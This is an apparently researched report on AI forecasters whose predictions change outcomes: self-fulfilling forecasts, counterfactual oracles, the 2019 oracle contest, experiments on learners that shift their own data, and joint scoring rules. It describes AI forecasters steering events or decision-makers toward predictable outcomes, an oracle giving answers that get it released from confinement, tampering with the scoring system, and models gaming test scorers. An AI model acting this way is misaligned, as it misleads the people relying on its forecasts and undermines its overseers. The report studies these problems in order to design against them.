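The first part compares the announcement with the observed frequency, and the second corrects for chance variation in that frequency. On average the result equals (p − f(p))², so the forecaster gains nothing by making the event more predictable. This average is correct even with only two cases, though the score would then be very noisy. The method could work for a hundred coastal districts that respond alike to the same warning, but it can't score the forecast for a single bank. It also gives the 5% and 99% bank forecasts the same expected loss of zero, so the forecaster has no reason to either prefer or avoid the run.

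### Training on the past

The case for expecting steering assumes that an AI forecaster will choose its answers to get the best score. But training a system with a score may not make it pursue that score.

The outcomes in a backtest are already settled, so several kinds of forecaster would do equally well in training and differ only once people act on their predictions. A developer therefore cannot tell from historical data which kind they have trained. Rubi and Johannes describe this problem in the essay *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, where they call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores the effect of its own prediction when choosing what to predict, and "consequence-aware" if it takes that effect into account.

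The two examples below show how much the difference could matter. They assume that saying nothing has the same effect as announcing a probability of zero.

| Type of forecaster | Coastal district, f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p | Bank, f(p) = 0.1 + 0.6p |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own effect | Announces 60%; true risk 30%; loss 0.300 | Announces 10%; true risk 16%; loss 0.138 |
| Allows for its effect and reports honestly | Announces 40%; true risk 40%; loss 0.240 | Announces 25%; true risk 25%; loss 0.188 |
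| Allows for its effect and minimises its loss | Announces 42.5%; true risk 38.75%; loss 0.239 | Announces 0%; true risk 10%; loss 0.100 |

A developer who compared live scores for banks like this one would prefer the forecaster that overlooks its own effect over the one that reports the risk correctly.

Rubi and Johannes gave a reason to expect honest reporting from a system trained on historical data. Both an honest forecaster and a score-maximising one have to estimate the probabilities, but the score-maximiser must also calculate which forecast to announce, and in training that extra calculation never improves its score. If training favours simpler procedures, it should favour the honest one. Suppose forecasts of 80% and 30% would both be self-consistent. A score-maximiser would choose 80% because its expected Brier loss is 0.16, compared with 0.21 for 30%. An honest forecaster would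 have no preference and would need some other way to choose.

They were less hopeful about full consequence-blindness. They thought it was the safest property an oracle could have, but it was unlikely to arise by default, and they knew of no training method that would make it more likely. They worried most about a powerful system that seeks predictable futures in general, because the most predictable futures might be ones in which everyone is dead.

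The simplicity argument is also incomplete, because a language model may already have learned on other tasks to look for whatever raises its score. In 2026, evaluators recorded frontier models gaming the scorers of tests, although these were not tests of forecasting.

### Incentives and selection

A forecast may already have affected a live outcome, unlike the outcomes used in a backtest. Even then, whether training rewards steering depends on how developers use the outcomes. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected to arguments that start from the best way to get a high reward and conclude that a trained model will behave that way. He wanted arguments about which models are among the candidates and which of those training will find. He was commenting on Stuart Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), which offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle.

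Christiano's objection applies to reassuring arguments as well as alarming ones. His example of bad reasoning was the claim that a model won't manipulate people because manipulation doesn't help it get a high reward. This reasoning is bad because the model may have learned to pursue something other than reward.

He said developers normally collect data while some version of the model is in use, then search for the settings that would have best predicted those data. A candidate model gets no credit for changes that its own announcements would have caused, because the announcements people heard came from other versions.

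In the coastal district example, which candidate scores better depends on whose forecasts are announced. Suppose the model in use announces a 40% chance of a drowning, and somebody drowns in 40% of districts. If the developer scores two candidates on these records, the one that forecasts 40% has a loss of 0.24, and the steering candidate, which forecasts 42.5%, has a loss of 0.2406. If the developer instead has each candidate issue warnings in its own districts, the steering candidate has the lower loss, at 0.23875.

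Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model in small steps, has the same property. After an announcement p and an outcome y, which is 1 or 0, the method moves p in proportion to 2(y − p). On average this is 2(f(p) − p), which is zero only when the forecast is self-consistent. The calculation treats y as given, so it leaves out the effect of p on y that lets steering improve the score. If training on the coastal district settles at any forecast, that forecast is 40%.

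Oesterheld and colleagues recommended this kind of training because it produces honest forecasts and the system does not choose among self-consistent forecasts to improve its score. The forecast it reaches depends on accidents such as its starting point. They also pointed out that other common methods restore the incentive to steer the outcome. In reinforcement learning, a developer may have the system try various announcements and train it to make the higher-scoring ones more often. If people act on those announcements, this procedure rewards the system for its influence, and in the coastal district it would move the forecast towards 42.5%.

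Christiano accepted that the normal procedure leads to a self-consistent forecast and asked why that would be bad. One possible answer is that, in the two-forecast bank example, the procedure can settle on 99% by accident and the bank still fails. But Christiano was looking specifically for powerful optimisation that works against people, and reaching a bad forecast by accident doesn't involve that kind of optimisation.

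In the same discussion, a commenter posting as evhub raised a different problem. Gradient descent does not distinguish between a model that tries to maximize its score on the current question and one that tries to maximize its score across all questions, as long as both give the same answers in training. We can therefore use selection arguments to show that training doesn't reward steering, but not that the resulting system will never steer.

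### Early experiments on learners that shift their own data

The main early experiments tested what happens when a developer adds a second layer of selection to a method that ignores its own influence. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) used small tasks in which a learner could improve its results either by predicting well or by changing the data it would face later. The paper called the incentive to change the data "hidden" if the learner did not act on it.

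In their prediction task, the learner had to guess two random numbers with an average of zero, so the best guess for each was zero. But if it guessed more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number stopped varying on the next step, making it perfectly predictable. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often guessed above 0.5 for the second number, despite the larger average error on that step.

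A second task used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each learner played against its own previous move. Cooperating lost the learner half a point immediately and gained it a full point on the next step. The researchers set the learners to count only the immediate reward, so they should always have defected. The ordinary method again led to defection, but population-based training often led to cooperation.

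Selection over a longer period explains part of this result, because learners that had cooperated earlier were better off when the researchers compared them. But the problem also appeared when the researchers compared learners after every step. They found that a learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated on the last step too, so cooperation tends to coincide with high rewards. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed for this reason in three of five runs without a second layer of selection. In those runs, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

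As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues also tried repeatedly moving learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited another. This brought the unwanted behaviour close to its normal level in both small tasks. It did not work well in their third experiment, a simulated news recommender whose choices changed what readers liked and which readers stayed. In that experiment, population-based training produced more accurate predictions and larger changes in the audience. The extra change appeared only among learners with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that weaker systems may fail to find an incentive that stronger ones exploit.

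These experiments used tiny models, and the researchers deliberately built in the opportunity to shift the data. They are relevant to AI forecasters because of the second layer of selection, in which developers choose which version to keep. Choosing the version that scores best on backtests does not reward steering, because the outcomes are already fixed. But if developers keep the version with the best record on live questions, and each version's customers act on its forecasts, this choice may favor steering even though no single training step rewards it.

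*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* gives language models the prisoner's dilemma task from the 2020 experiments. A commenter on the post objected that a language model also simulates behaviour, which makes it hard to tell whether the model itself values later rewards. A model that cooperates may be imitating the many accounts of people cooperating in prisoner's dilemmas in its training text. One suggestion was to set the task in material far from the training data, perhaps in an invented language, so that simple imitation would not produce the answer.

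## Forecasting what would happen if nobody saw the forecast

A forecaster can't gain by steering an event if its developers score only the forecasts that nobody sees. Armstrong and O'Rorke based the counterfactual oracle on this idea. The oracle answers every question, but a random draw occasionally keeps an answer secret, and only the secret answers count towards its score.

### How the oracle earns its score

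Each question goes through the same steps:

1. A user asks about something that a machine can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle produces its answer, which nobody reads yet.
3. A random draw decides whether to withhold the answer. Armstrong and O'Rorke call this withholding an erasure, and it has a small, fixed probability.
4. After an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.
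5. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

Let s be the event's probability when nobody sees the forecast, and let ε be the probability of an erasure. An oracle that announces p then has an expected Brier loss of:

ε[(p − s)² + s(1 − s)]

This loss has the same two terms as the one in the previous section, with the fixed number s in place of f(p). Nobody reads p in the cases that count toward the loss, so p can't make the event more predictable. The loss is lowest when p = s, however small ε is. In the coastal district, where f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p and silence has the same effect as announcing zero, s is 60% and so is the oracle's forecast. Shading the forecast to 42.5%, which reduced the loss when people heard the forecast, would now increase the loss.

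The question also has exactly one right answer. In the example where officials evacuate if the announced risk is 50% or more, no public forecast could be right, but the risk without a forecast is 90%. The oracle announces 90%, the officials evacuate, and the risk falls to 10%. Similarly, a bank with self-consistent forecasts of 5% and 99% has only one probability of failing if nobody hears a forecast, so the oracle has nothing to choose between. This design removes the oracle's incentive to pick an answer for its effects, but the published answer may still start a run.

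Armstrong and O'Rorke assumed a worst case in which the oracle can give at least one answer that would lead its readers to release it from confinement. An ordinary oracle would choose that answer because escape brings the highest possible reward. A counterfactual oracle would gain nothing from it, because by the time anyone reads the answer, the oracle has already received a reward of zero and shut down.

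They also trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, profits ranged from 0 to 25. If people did see it, a company earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the predicted amount. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a public prediction of 6. The network learned only from the withheld predictions, and its error fell to zero on those but not on the published ones. By the experiment's formula, actual profits exceed a perfectly trained network's published predictions by 30%, which gives an average squared error of about 19.

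### What has to stay hidden

The formula depends on p having no effect on the outcome after an erasure. If anyone who can influence the event learns the answer before the automated system has recorded the outcome, the forecaster again has an incentive to steer the outcome. The scoring system must also be immune to manipulation, because it sees the answer.

A less obvious leak occurs when users repeat a question. Users who have lost an answer will want a replacement, but Armstrong and O'Rorke warn them not to put the same question to a second oracle. People would read the second oracle's answer and act on it, and the result would affect the first oracle's score. If the first oracle predicted this, it would forecast a world in which people had heard a forecast. Rubi and Johannes thought operators would probably repeat questions in practice, perhaps in different words. They added that answers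 to related questions can also reveal a hidden answer.

The users must also produce an outcome to score. If they ask whether a medical treatment will work and the draw withholds the answer, somebody has to try the treatment anyway. Otherwise the oracle has no incentive to answer that kind of question well.

The oracle must also optimize only its score on the current question. If it optimized later scores too, it could use a published answer to make later questions easier, even though the published answer itself earns no score. Armstrong and O'Rorke state this requirement, but the scoring rule doesn't guarantee it, and neither does gradient descent, as the previous section explained.

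### A simulation of four oracles

Armstrong later compared the counterfactual oracle with three other designs in a simulation. On each turn, an oracle predicted a number between −5 and 5, and the outcome depended partly on that prediction. The loss was the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. Armstrong invented a curve relating the average outcome to the prediction, with two self-consistent predictions, −2 and 4, at which the average outcome equals the prediction.

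How much the outcome varied also depended on the prediction. Its standard deviation was 0 when x was −2.5 or lower, 1 when x was between −2.5 and 1, and x above that. The two self-consistent predictions, −2 and 4, therefore had expected losses of 1 and 16. Armstrong also added a tiny range around 2.5 in which the prediction always matched the outcome perfectly, to represent an answer that gets a perfect score by hacking the system or tricking people.

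One oracle ignored its own influence, starting with a random guess and then always predicting the average of the outcomes so far. Armstrong ran it 1,000 times for 10,000 turns each. In 69.3% of runs, its predictions settled at 4, with a loss of 16. In the other 30.7%, they fell to the lower limit of −5 and stayed there, with a loss of 9. This split roughly matches the share of starting points below −2 (30% of the range), where the average outcome is always lower than the prediction. The oracle's loss was higher after it had finished learning than early on.

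The low-bandwidth oracle accounted for the effect of its predictions but could choose only from a short list, in this case the 11 whole numbers from −5 to 5. Armstrong and O'Rorke had proposed this restriction as another safeguard, arguing that a list of harmless answers can't contain a manipulative message. The oracle tried the numbers in rotation for 1,000 turns, then repeated the one with the lowest average loss for the remaining 9,000. It chose −2 in 50.3% of runs and −3 in 49.7%. Both have an expected loss of 1. A prediction of −2 is right on average, with outcomes varying around it, but a prediction of −3 is wrong every time because it always produces an outcome of −4.

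The high-bandwidth oracle worked the same way but could choose from 101 values, spaced 0.1 apart. It found −2.5, the legitimate prediction with the lowest loss (0.25). But it also found 2.5, the cheating answer with zero loss, and repeated that for the rest of the run.

On each turn, the counterfactual oracle had a 1 in 10 chance of an erasure, in which the world received a 0 instead of the oracle's prediction. The oracle learned only from turns with an erasure. The average outcome after a 0 is 1, and the oracle's prediction quickly settled at 1. Its training did not favor 2.5, because the world never received the oracle's prediction on the turns it learned from.

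Armstrong reported that this oracle's loss fell to zero, but he was measuring the prediction's distance from the average outcome. The outcomes after an erasure still have a standard deviation of 1, so the loss is 1 on the measure he used for the other designs. On the other nine turns in ten, the oracle's prediction of 1 is published and the average outcome is 2. The expected loss of a published prediction is therefore 2, which is far lower than 16 but higher than the low-bandwidth oracle's 1. Armstrong drew the curve to show these behaviours, so the percentages don't indicate how often real forecasters would show them.

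### A contest for useful questions

A counterfactual oracle is worth building only if people can think of questions whose answers are still useful after people read them. On 31 July 2019, Stuart Armstrong opened his month-long contest for such questions on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site. Of the $1,000 fund, $350 was for questions for a counterfactual oracle, $350 was for questions for a low-bandwidth oracle, and $300 was for interesting ideas that didn't quite work.

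Armstrong wanted questions that were safe and useful, ideally offering huge benefits and complete safety under minimal assumptions. After seeing some early entries, he also asked entrants to specify how long each episode would last and how to calculate the outcome by the time it ended. He judged the entries himself, by argument alone, because there was no working oracle to test them on.

One of his own examples showed how users could get advice indirectly. Suppose they want to fund the best of many research teams. They commit that if the draw withholds the oracle's answer, they will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare the results. They then ask the oracle which team would most consistently beat a randomly chosen rival. The comparison provides a result for scoring the oracle's answer, so the oracle is predicting the judgement that the users would have reached without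 it.

Almost a year later, Armstrong announced in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* that Wei Dai had won the prize for counterfactual questions, which any one of several of Dai's entries would have merited. Armstrong thought the best suggestions sped up difficult work by having the oracle report what people would have achieved if they had done it. For example, Dai proposed asking for the best posts that would appear on the forum during some future period. If the draw withheld the answer, software would compare the predicted posts with the real ones.

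Dai extended this to newspapers, journals and websites in an entry called "Plagiarize the future". Someone who read a prediction of next month's newspaper could learn of a disaster in time to prepare for it or prevent it, because the predicted newspaper would describe the disaster as it would have happened without the warning. Dai warned, however, that the oracle could not predict disasters severe enough to disable its own feedback. A related entry, "Pre-crime", proposed having the oracle predict crimes so that the police could prevent them, and scoring its withheld answers against a database of actual crimes.

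Even accurate predictions of text can be dangerous. Another participant, Chris Leong, asked what would happen if a different AI would have written some of the predicted posts to manipulate people. The oracle could reproduce the manipulation without having any bad motive. Dai suggested predicting a private forum within a research team instead. A commenter called cousin_it argued that every oracle that gives long answers poses this danger, and that nobody should use them. Dai thought this was too categorical, because using such an oracle might still be the best option in some circumstances.

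### Training on a random sample of questions

About six weeks after the contest opened, Dai (2019) argued in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that the design was a version of a familiar method, online supervised learning. In supervised learning, a developer gives a model examples with known answers, called labels, and adjusts the model to reduce its errors. The method is "online" when training continues while people use the system. An erasure means that the draw has picked the current question as a training example. The eventual outcome is the label, and withholding the model's answer prevents it from affecting that outcome.

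Armstrong had already moved partly towards this view. Christiano had asked whether the oracle needed a reward to pursue, or whether a system that only predicts the next item in a sequence would do. Armstrong agreed that a sequence predictor would be enough in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019). Developers can mark each erasure in the system's record of past events, then always ask what would come next if the mark were present.

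The random draw has another advantage over training on old data. Questions change over time, so a model that did well on last year's may do badly on this year's. The draw happens after the model has answered, so if the model can't predict the result, the scored questions are a fair sample of all the questions people are asking, and a model that answers the sample well should answer the rest equally well. Dai borrowed this remedy from Christiano, who had described it in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*.

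But the sampling argument guarantees only that the oracle's answers to the unscored questions are equally good estimates of what would happen if nobody saw those answers. They may not match what happens once people have read them. The network in the company experiment perfectly predicted what would happen if nobody saw its forecasts, but those forecasts were wrong once people had read them.

Dai originally claimed that this kind of training made both self-confirming predictions and cheating on the score impossible. Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, objected that a physical system computes the score, and that a capable oracle might find a way to interfere with it. Christiano replied that gradient descent does not push a model towards such interference, so the problem was what goal the trained model ends up with. Dai then changed his mind, reasoning that even a model whose goal was to make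 its answer match the label might try to change the label. A safe model would have to reduce its error while acting as if it had no influence on the label, and Dai called such a model "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

### The cost of withholding answers

Because only withheld answers are scored, the oracle learns slowly about rare events. If an event happens on 1% of occasions and the draw withholds 10% of answers, the oracle gets an average of one scored occurrence in 1,000 episodes and has a 37% chance of getting none. At one question a day, 1,000 episodes take almost three years.

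Small errors are therefore hard to detect. Suppose the true probability is 1%, and one oracle forecasts 1% while another forecasts 2%. Their expected Brier losses differ by only 0.0001, and a developer would need about 400 scored questions before that difference was as large as its standard error. With 10% erasure, that means about 4,000 questions in all. Developers can make up for some of the missing data by first training the oracle on past events, since nobody had seen its forecasts when those events happened. But the oracle can't learn from past events what has changed since, which is the main reason to train it on current questions.

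Withholding answers to get feedback also means withholding warnings, which does the most harm where warnings work best. Take a hundred districts like the one in the evacuation example, where the risk of a disaster is 90% without a warning and 10% with one. If every district gets its warning, about 10 will have a disaster. If the draw withholds a tenth of the warnings, the expected number rises to 18.

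Withholding alarming forecasts less often, as a compromise, would give the oracle an incentive to exaggerate some risks. Suppose the draw withholds 10% of forecasts below 50% and only 1% of the rest. For an event with an unwarned probability of 40%, an honest forecast has an expected loss of 0.024. A forecast of 50% has an expected loss of only 0.0025, because it is rarely scored. Developers could correct for this by giving scored forecasts of 50% or more ten times the weight, so that honest forecasts would again have the lowest expected loss, but the oracle's training on alarming forecasts would then depend on even fewer cases.

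*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the world model the system uses for planning. In reality, everyone gets every warning. This avoids the extra disasters, but if the system's model of the unwarned world is wrong, there are no real unwarned outcomes to correct it.

### When other oracles keep talking

Withholding one oracle's forecast still leaves people reacting to any forecasts that other oracles publish. Rubi and Johannes imagined OpenAI and DeepMind each asking its own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle would assume that people would see the other's forecast but not its own. If one oracle's forecast failed to match the resulting prices, the other would adjust to it, and both could settle only on self-consistent forecasts.

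In the coastal district, the effect is large. Suppose two agencies use such oracles with independent 10% erasures, and residents respond in the same way whether they hear a forecast once or twice. When the draw withholds one agency's forecast, residents still hear the other's nine times out of ten. If both oracles announce p, the average risk in the cases that count is:

0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × (0.6 − 0.5p) = 0.6 − 0.45p

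The two forecasts settle at about 41%, where this equals p. That is close to the self-consistent forecast of 40% and far from the unwarned risk of 60%. Users who took 41% to be the risk without a forecast would underestimate that risk by nearly a third.

The agencies could solve this by using a single shared draw to decide when to withhold both forecasts. But every influential forecaster would have to join in, including competitors who profit from publishing. If an event has several self-consistent forecasts, a group of oracles that doesn't coordinate might settle on any of them. The outcome for a fragile bank could be just as bad, even though no single oracle would have chosen the forecast for its effects.

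### An answer about a different world

Other researchers, including Bengio and colleagues, had suggested asking oracles only counterfactual questions. Heitzig objects that people who have read an answer know it was not withheld, so a forecast that assumes it was does not describe their situation. In the coastal district, the oracle's forecast of 60% would be twice the risk that residents face once they have heard it. Armstrong had conceded the point when he announced his contest, writing of the oracle's answer that "it's about another world, that we don't inhabit". Heitzig would instead ask what will happen once people have read the answer, and have the oracle report a set of values.

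Defenders of the design can reply that a planner needs to know the unwarned risk. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that people who ask about future dangers want predictions that will stop themselves from coming true. An official deciding whether to pay for an evacuation has to know how bad things would be without one. The self-consistent forecast of 40% already assumes that some residents will respond to it by leaving. An official who evacuates districts at 50% would see that forecast and not evacuate, even though the unwarned risk is 60%.

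The official can also use erasures to check the forecasts. If they are well calibrated, a drowning should occur in about 60 of every 100 districts where the draw withheld a 60% forecast and no other warning went out. The hospital records described earlier can't be used for this check.

This reply works for people who can change the event, but less well for those who just want to know what will happen. For the analyst's bank, a counterfactual oracle would announce a 10% risk of failure, and the announcement would raise the risk to 16%. A depositor deciding whether to move her savings needs the 16% figure, since other depositors will have read the forecast too. The objection doesn't apply to the height of a tide, which is the same whether or not anyone sees the forecast.

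Another of Dai's contest entries suggests a partial way around the problem. In "Debate prep", a political campaign asks the oracle to predict a coming debate, uses the prediction to prepare its candidate, and asks again. The campaign repeats this until the candidate consistently wins or an erasure interrupts the process. Each new answer reflects everything people did in response to the earlier ones. An official on the coast could likewise announce 60% and then ask again. The oracle would answer 30%, the risk now that residents have heard the first warning. That answer stays correct as long as the official keeps it private and doesn't act on it.

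Even a planner may need to know more than the risk without a warning. Suppose two districts each face a 60% risk if no warning is given. In one, a warning would cut the risk to 30%, while in the other the roads are already flooded and a warning would make no difference. A counterfactual oracle would give the same forecast for both. To decide where to send the only rescue boats, the planner would need to know the risk in each district for each place the boats could go.

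## Forecasting the result of each possible decision

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome under each possible action. For example, a planner placing rescue boats can ask how likely a drowning is if the boats go north and how likely it is if they go south. The forecaster does not predict where the boats will go, and the planner uses the probabilities to decide. The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, already publishes conditional forecasts of global temperature under several air pollution scenarios.

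Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives the main reason to expect forecasting the result of each possible decision to help. A forecast changes an outcome through the action people take in response to it, so a forecast that already specifies the action has no further influence to account for.

### Why a right answer exists again

In the evacuation example, where no single public forecast could be right, a conditional forecast gives a risk of 90% if officials do nothing and 10% if they evacuate. The officials evacuate, and the 10% figure is right. Boeken and colleagues resolve their Covid-19 example in the same way. A forecast of many infections without social distancing and few with it is correct whatever policymakers do.

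They explain this with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. One arrow runs from the forecast F to the action A, and another from A to the outcome Y. If nothing else connects F to Y, then:

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A)

Here do(F) means that the forecaster announces F. According to the equation, once we know the action, the announcement adds no information about the outcome. Boeken and colleagues call such an outcome "forecast-invariant". The conditional forecast then has exactly one right answer.

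The equation fails if the forecast affects the outcome other than through the officials' decision. For example, residents who read "90% if officials do nothing" may leave on their own. It can also fail if something else affects both the decision and the outcome. Suppose officials know which sea walls are weak. After an alarming forecast they evacuate every district, but after a mild one they evacuate only the districts with weak walls. The average risk in the evacuated districts is then higher after the mild forecast, so the right figure for "risk with evacuation" again depends on the forecast.

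Boeken and colleagues proved that a causal diagram alone can guarantee a correct conditional forecast only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the action. If the forecast can also affect the outcome in another way, there is some possible response to it that would make every forecast wrong, even for the actions people take. A correct forecast may still exist in a particular case, as it did in the coastal district. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice.

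Where it does hold, one round of retraining is enough to find the relation between action and outcome, because that relation stays the same when developers replace the model. This result assumes ample data, a model flexible enough to fit them, and that every action has some chance of following every forecast.

### A false forecast that nobody can catch

A forecaster might not give the right answer even when one exists. Suppose action A succeeds with probability 0.6 and action B with probability 0.1. A decision-maker takes whichever action has the higher forecast, then uses the Brier score to grade only the forecast for that action.

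- If the forecaster honestly reports 0.6 and 0.1, she takes A, and the expected loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.
- If the forecaster reports 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B, she takes B, and the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

The false forecast cuts the forecaster's loss by more than half, but it also cuts the decision-maker's chance of success from 60% to 10%. She never discovers the error because she never tries A. Over many such decisions, the actions she took would succeed 10% of the time, as forecast, so the forecaster would look perfectly calibrated.

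The Brier score again rewards the forecaster for steering the decision-maker toward the action with the more predictable outcome, but the forecaster can now do this without misstating any forecast that she will test. This incentive disappears when the better action is also the more predictable one. If A succeeded with probability 0.95 and B with probability 0.4, the forecaster's expected loss would be 0.0475 if it were honest and 0.24 if it steered her to B.

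Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. The best-scoring ordinary forecast for this patient is exactly 70%, which is just low enough that the unit withholds the care. Its expected loss is 0.13. If the unit instead asks for two conditional forecasts, one with the care and one without, honest forecasts lead it to give the care, and the expected loss is 0.16. A forecaster can lower that loss to 0.09 by reporting 90% without the care and more than 90% with it. Under both best-scoring forecasts, the patient goes without the care and has a 90% chance of dying.

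The problem extends beyond the Brier score. As Hudson recounts, Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can get a single forecaster to report in a way that always leads the decision-maker to her best action.

A decision-maker can avoid this result by paying the forecaster for success. Boeken and colleagues propose paying it the value of the outcome plus a bonus for accuracy. The bonus has to be smaller than the gap in expected value between any two actions. In the A and B example, success is worth 1 and the gap is 0.5, so she could offer a bonus of 0.4 × (1 − Brier loss). An honest forecaster's expected payment is then 0.904, compared with 0.464 for one that steers her to B.

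This requires her to put a value on every outcome and to know roughly how much the actions differ before she has the forecasts. In a post about the joint scoring work, *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson adds that if the payment depends on her later report of how things went, the forecaster has an incentive to bribe or threaten her. Paying for results also gives the forecaster a stake in what happens, which the designers of oracles had hoped to avoid.

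### Trying every action some of the time

The same problem arises in a decision market, where traders bet on the result of each possible action. The organiser uses the prices to choose an action and cancels the bets on the others. A trader can therefore make an action look worse by betting against it, and loses no money if the organiser then rejects it.

Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that the organiser can fix this by taking every action with some probability and dividing the score by that probability. Let P_A and P_B be the probabilities of taking each action, and L_A and L_B the expected Brier losses on each forecast. The expected total is:

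P_A × (L_A / P_A) + P_B × (L_B / P_B) = L_A + L_B

Dividing each loss by the probability of taking the chosen action cancels that probability in the expected loss, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing which action is likely to be taken. Suppose the event has a probability of 0.6 under action A and 0.1 under action B, and the decision-maker takes the action with the higher forecast nine times in ten and the other action one time in ten. Under squared-error loss, honest forecasts have an expected loss of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, and reporting 0.05 for A raises it to about 0.63. Without the division, honest forecasts would have an expected loss of 0.225, and reporting 0.05 for A would lower it to 0.135.

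To keep the forecasts honest, the decision-maker must sometimes take the worse action, which lowers her chance of success from 60% to 55%. In the evacuation example, leaving a tenth of the districts unevacuated would do as much harm as withholding a tenth of a counterfactual oracle's warnings.

The decision-maker could randomise less often, but she would learn more slowly. If she takes an action once in a thousand decisions, she gets a single outcome with a weight of 1,000. Hudson also doubts that people can commit to taking terrible actions at random, or that they know the exact probabilities with which they choose. If the random draw selected leaving people in the path of a flood, an official would probably ignore it. A forecaster that expected this could misreport the risk of leaving them there.

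### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson's remedy is to ask two or more forecasters and score each one relative to the others. If the decision-maker takes action a, forecaster i receives:

S_i = s(p_i,a) − average of s(p_j,a) over the other forecasters

Here s is an ordinary proper score in which higher is better, and p_i,a is forecaster i's forecast for action a. The forecasters' scores always add up to zero, so one can gain only at the expense of another. With two forecasters and the Brier score, the first one's expected score is the second one's loss minus its own:

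[(p₂ − q)² + q(1 − q)] − [(p₁ − q)² + q(1 − q)] = (p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)²

The true probability of success under the chosen action is q. The uncertainty term q(1 − q), which gave forecasters a reason to steer the outcome, cancels because a more predictable outcome helps both forecasters equally. Neither gains by steering toward one.

The decision-maker also needs a rule for handling disagreement. In Hudson's main version, the decision-maker judges each action by the most favourable forecast that anyone gives it. If both forecasters report 0.05 for A, she takes B and both score zero. But either could gain about 0.30 from its rival by switching to 0.6, which would lead her to take A. A forecaster that exaggerates the prospects of B by reporting 0.95 gets her to take B, but then loses about 0.72 to an honest rival.

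Hudson's main theorem holds for any number of actions and outcomes. Under the theorem, honest reporting by all forecasters is an equilibrium, meaning that none of them can do better by changing only its own report. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes her best action and all the forecasts for that action are correct.

The proof is easiest to follow with two forecasters whose scores sum to zero. Either can guarantee a score of zero by copying the other, so both must expect zero in equilibrium. If one makes a bad action look so good that the decision-maker takes it, the other could score above zero by telling the truth about that action without changing the decision. If one understates how good the best action is, the other could score above zero by reporting it correctly and getting it chosen. Neither case can therefore be an equilibrium.

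Hudson also proved that any symmetric scoring rule with this guarantee must have the same zero-sum form, and concluded that such incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

A decision-maker who does not want to ignore the less favourable forecast can average the forecasts instead, if there are only two forecasters and her preferences meet a standard consistency condition. With more forecasters, averaging can preserve a mistake that no single forecaster can correct. Suppose twelve forecasters report 0 for A and 0.1 for B. Even if one switched to 1 for A and 0 for B, the average would be 0.083 for A and 0.092 for B, and she would still choose B. The preprint version, *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), proves that averaging works for larger groups if the forecasters can coordinate, because eleven of the twelve could correct the error together and raise their scores by doing so.

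### Forecasters who know different things

The theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If one knows less, competing against it no longer ensures that the others report honestly. Suppose an ignorant forecaster reports 0.5 for everything, and the decision-maker averages its forecasts with a well-informed forecaster's. The ignorant forecaster's loss is always 0.25. If the informed one reports honestly, the decision-maker takes A, and the informed one gains 0.25 − 0.24 = 0.01. If it instead reports 0.05 for A, the averages are 0.275 for A and 0.3 for B, so she takes B and the informed one gains 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16.

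Hudson spent much of the project looking for a rule that would work when forecasters have private information, and came to doubt that one exists. One obstacle is that the decision-maker's choice depends on what the other forecasters reported. Each forecaster therefore has an incentive to predict how an action would turn out given that the decision-maker chose it, which may differ from its current estimate. Two copies of one model would have the same knowledge. But each would also have to treat the other's forecast as fixed, even though both will give the same answer, and nobody knows how to make them do so.

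Hudson tested the method in a small artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences was more likely to choose actions whose forecasts better matched those preferences. Hudson deliberately rewarded each model during training for influencing that choice.

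Models trained without the zero-sum score became the most accurate about whichever action the decision-maker chose, but their accuracy across all eight actions rose, then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With the zero-sum score, accuracy across all the actions kept rising, and so did her results. This was true whether a model competed against an identical copy or a version with small random differences.

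In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Competition between slightly different versions removed more of the steering than ending the reward for it did, a statistically significant difference. Competition between identical copies did about as well as ending the reward. Ordinary gradient descent already leaves out a forecast's effect on the outcome, so the zero-sum score may add less in ordinary training than the first experiment suggests. In the main runs, the simulated decision-maker also gave every action some chance of being chosen, so any forecast could be tested.

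### What to tell a doctor or a caseworker

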